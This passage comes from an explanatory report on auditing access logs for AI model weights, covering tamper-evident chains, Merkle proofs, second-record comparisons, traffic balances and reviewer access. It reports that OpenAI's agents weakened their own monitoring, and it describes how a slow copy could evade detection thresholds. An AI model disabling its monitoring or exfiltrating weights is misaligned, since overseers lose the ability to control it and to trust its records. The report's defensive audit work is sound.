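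But the developer would normally hold the key to its own log. An administrator with that key could change entry 500, recalculate everything after it and produce a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI-assisted genetic design, acknowledges a similar weakness in its own log, where one administrator controls both the log and the software that verifies it. Someone could also delete entries from the end of the chain, and the rest would look like a shorter log.

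A second party can remedy this by holding the latest fingerprint and the number of entries. The hypothetical developer could send both to its reviewer every evening. The reviewer would learn only how many entries there were, but the developer could no longer change those entries without detection.

Some systems also protect the log on a machine that an attacker has already taken over. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes one designed to reveal deleted or forged entries and to let an auditor identify the intact entries before the first change. Investigators could still rely on those entries after a theft.

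A Merkle tree makes it easier to show a reviewer individual entries. The software calculates a fingerprint for each entry, then one for each pair of fingerprints, and repeats the pairing until only one is left, called the root. A million entries need 20 rounds of pairing, because 2^20 is just over a million.

Suppose the developer gives the reviewer the root, and the reviewer then asks for entry 731,204. The developer supplies the entry and 20 other fingerprints from the tree, and the reviewer uses them to recalculate the root. If the result matches, the entry is the one that was in the log when the developer sent the root. The 20 fingerprints take up only 640 bytes and need not reveal any other entry, provided the software adds a random number to each entry before fingerprinting it. Otherwise, someone could guess a short entry and test the guess against its fingerprint. With this method,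 the reviewer would detect it if the developer tidied up an entry after the reviewer picked it.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines chains and trees in a working system for AI agents. It encrypts the entries, lets the operator disclose them one at a time, and stores fingerprints on a blockchain, where the operator can't replace them without being noticed. Its stated goals exclude completeness, because the system protects only the events that reach it and can't show that none are missing.

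The people who can read the weights should not also control the log. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites American government security standards that call for separating such duties and protecting audit records from unauthorised changes. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that its agents had weakened its monitoring, so logs need protection from any person or software with internal access.

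### Why a second record matters

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested logs that were false from the start. They studied the programs that run AI agents and record what the agents do. In 14 runs they made one of these programs leave the AI model's reply out of its record, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model had never produced. The program protected its records with a hash chain, which passed verification in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after the program wrote them.

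Careful reading did not reliably detect altered records either. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 other records and mixed them with the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. One AI model flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. Neither of the two AI models asked to judge whether a record was faithful could distinguish records with a missing reply from faithful ones.

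Comparing the record with a second one worked much better. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the messages passing between the program and the model, then checked the program's record against it for messages that had been left out or invented. In one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 unaltered records.

The ledger also revealed gaps that nobody had planted. One widely used program, running unmodified, left some of the model's requests out of its record in 19 of 28 runs. It had rejected these requests without recording them or the rejections. A discrepancy in a weight-access log could have a similarly ordinary explanation, so inspectors should ask about it before accusing anyone.

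These experiments used records of AI agents' work, not weight-access logs, but it is fairly safe to infer that a weight-access log has the same weakness when one system both grants access and writes the only record of it.

### Searching for accesses the log missed

A reviewer could look for missing accesses in several ways, each with its own blind spot.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
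|---|---|---|
| Missing entry numbers and unusual silences | Deleted entries, or logging that someone switched off | Accesses that never received a number |
| Comparison with the use of encryption keys | Decryption of the weight files with no matching entry | Copying from a machine that has already decrypted them |
| Comparison with network traffic | Large transfers with no matching entry | Slow leaks, or a drive that someone carries out |
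| Comparison with staff records | Accounts in use while their owners were on leave | Theft by somebody on duty |
| Test accesses without warning | Routes to the weights that the log doesn't cover | Routes that nobody tests |
| Search for copies outside the logged stores | Forgotten backups and unregistered copies | Copies outside the developer's systems |

Gaps in the log are easy to check for. A million entries a year is about 114 an hour, so 40 minutes would normally produce about 76. If the log shows none, something stopped the logging, even if the administrator also deleted the entry about switching it off. But this check would not reveal a program that left one access out of the log and numbered the next entry as usual.

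Comparing key releases with the access log works if the developer keeps its weight files encrypted and a separate system, run by a different team, releases the keys. Each release should then match a read in the access log, and vice versa. Suppose the key system shows a release at 00:31, during the 40-minute gap, to an account that several engineers share. The reviewer would know that someone had obtained a key to the weights, but not who it was or whether they had made a copy. Zhao describes a similar case, in which a mail server shows four emails and an agent's log shows only three. The fourth could have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, so the reviewer needs another record to decide.

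A reviewer can treat network traffic as a material balance. If 72 terabytes leave the storage machines in a day, and repeated transmissions make the measurement uncertain by 1%, the formula that the IAEA used for plutonium plants puts the smallest detectable loss at 3.29 × 1% × 72, or about 2.4 terabytes. That is more than a full 1.8-terabyte model. If the reviewer calculates the balance every hour, only 3 terabytes pass through between balances and the threshold falls to about 0.1 terabytes, low enough to reveal a full copy made within the hour, even one shrunk to 450 gigabytes.

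A thief could still avoid detection by copying the weights slowly. At 10 megabits per second, only 4.5 gigabytes would leave each hour, which is far below the threshold. The theft would pass as measurement error, like a small diversion of plutonium. To catch it, the reviewer would need to know the traffic's destination as well as its volume.

A reviewer could measure how much the log misses by repeating the mock theft of a dummy file without warning, using a different route each time. If the log misses 5% of accesses at random, 45 tests have a 90% chance of including at least one miss. If it misses 1%, the reviewer needs 230 tests for the same chance. But a thief doesn't choose routes at random, so the tests should concentrate on unusual ones, such as restoring an old backup or reading the files with an administrator's account.

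A reviewer can start a search for stray copies by checking for files with the same fingerprints as the weight files, since an exact copy has the same fingerprint. Changing one number in a copy changes its fingerprint, so the reviewer should also look for large files that nobody can explain. This search resembles complementary access, but a copied file leaves no residue like the dust that inspectors wiped from North Korea's glove boxes. Once the thief has deleted the copy from the developer's systems, there may be nothing to find.

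The results are more convincing in combination because, as with South Africa's plant records, a forger would have to falsify the access log, the key records and the traffic data consistently. That protection disappears if one administrator controls all three. Dai and colleagues' experiment supports only the comparison with a second record. Using that comparison on keys and traffic, and applying the other tests to model weights, extends nuclear and security practice by analogy. There appears to be no published trial of how well the tests would work together at a leading AI developer.

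### Objections to opening the log

Developers have good reason not to hand over the raw log. It shows when individual employees work, what they work on and which mistakes they make. A year of entries could reveal that somebody regularly logs in at three in the morning or stopped work for two months.

The developer could replace names with pseudonyms. As long as Engineer K is always "Person 217", the reviewer can see that the same person who received permission for three files copied 96. The reviewer could ask for a name only when an entry needed explaining. But if the developer assigns the pseudonyms, it could split up a suspicious pattern by giving one person two of them. The two sides could prevent this by jointly sealing the list of names at the start, as the IAEA and national authorities do with reference photographs at enrichment plants. Pseudonyms are also weak protection in a team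 of five, where shifts and job titles may reveal who everyone is.

The second objection is that the log would help a thief. It shows which accounts are worth attacking, which machines hold the weights and when the monitoring goes down for maintenance. Hurel and colleagues describe a similar impasse in model testing, where developers restrict access because of security concerns and evaluators lack the information they need.

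Reading the log on site would reduce this risk. Gomez and colleagues suggest a "clean room" for the most sensitive material, with no outside network, no way to copy text or take screenshots, and a record of everything the reviewer does. Charnock and colleagues add accounts that expire automatically and escorts for visitors. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish go further and propose the guarded, shielded rooms in which governments read secret documents or, as a cheaper alternative, locked-down laptops with no ports for drives or printers. They were writing about audits of models, partly in response to the January 2024 leak of a model that the French company Mistral had shared with business partners.

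A log needs different protection from a model because reading rooms are better at preventing copying than at stopping reviewers from remembering what they read. It is very hard to smuggle 1.8 terabytes of model weights out of a room without a drive, but a reviewer can easily remember the name of one powerful account. A reviewer who works for several developers might pass on such knowledge without meaning to, a risk that Charnock and colleagues raise about evaluators.

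According to Gomez and colleagues, OpenAI let Apollo Research inspect the normally hidden reasoning of two of its models, o3 and o4-mini, for a limited time and at a limited rate. This shows that a developer and an outsider can agree on restricted access to sensitive technical material, but Apollo was studying how the models behaved, not who had accessed their weights.

Alternatively, the reviewer could see only the results of queries. A query for the number of full copies that lacked an approval naming every file would return "1" without revealing any names or machines. Inspectors at centrifuge plants accept a similar restriction when their enrichment readings show only pass or fail. They can rely on these readings because they know what the instrument measures. A log reviewer would need to examine the query software and see a few of the underlying entries to check that it had counted correctly.

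Even query results alone can reveal what one person did. If four people copied the model in March, and the count falls to three when the reviewer excludes Person 217, then Person 217 copied it. The developer could limit the number of queries or refuse combinations like this one, but it could also use refusals to block awkward questions. Both sides would need to agree in advance on who decides whether a query is allowed, the same difficulty that arose with managed access.

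Cost is the weakest of the three objections when it comes to storage and computing, since a gigabyte a year is trivial for a company that trains large models. The expensive part is the staff time needed to connect the access log to the key records and the approval system, explain oddities and investigate alarms. Gomez and colleagues note that continuous, automated auditing spares staff from repeated requests for records, but needs a large initial investment and specialists whom audit teams often lack. Somebody must also check the automated tools.

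An independent copy also adds a security risk, because a thief could steal the log from the reviewer's server. Zhao recommends that a second record keep only the fields needed to reach a verdict, with limits on who can read it and how long it is kept. For the invented developer, these fields might be the time, a pseudonym, the fingerprints of the files, the amount of data, a code for the destination and the approval number. They would show that Person 217 had copied 96 files with permission for three, without revealing which machine a thief should attack.
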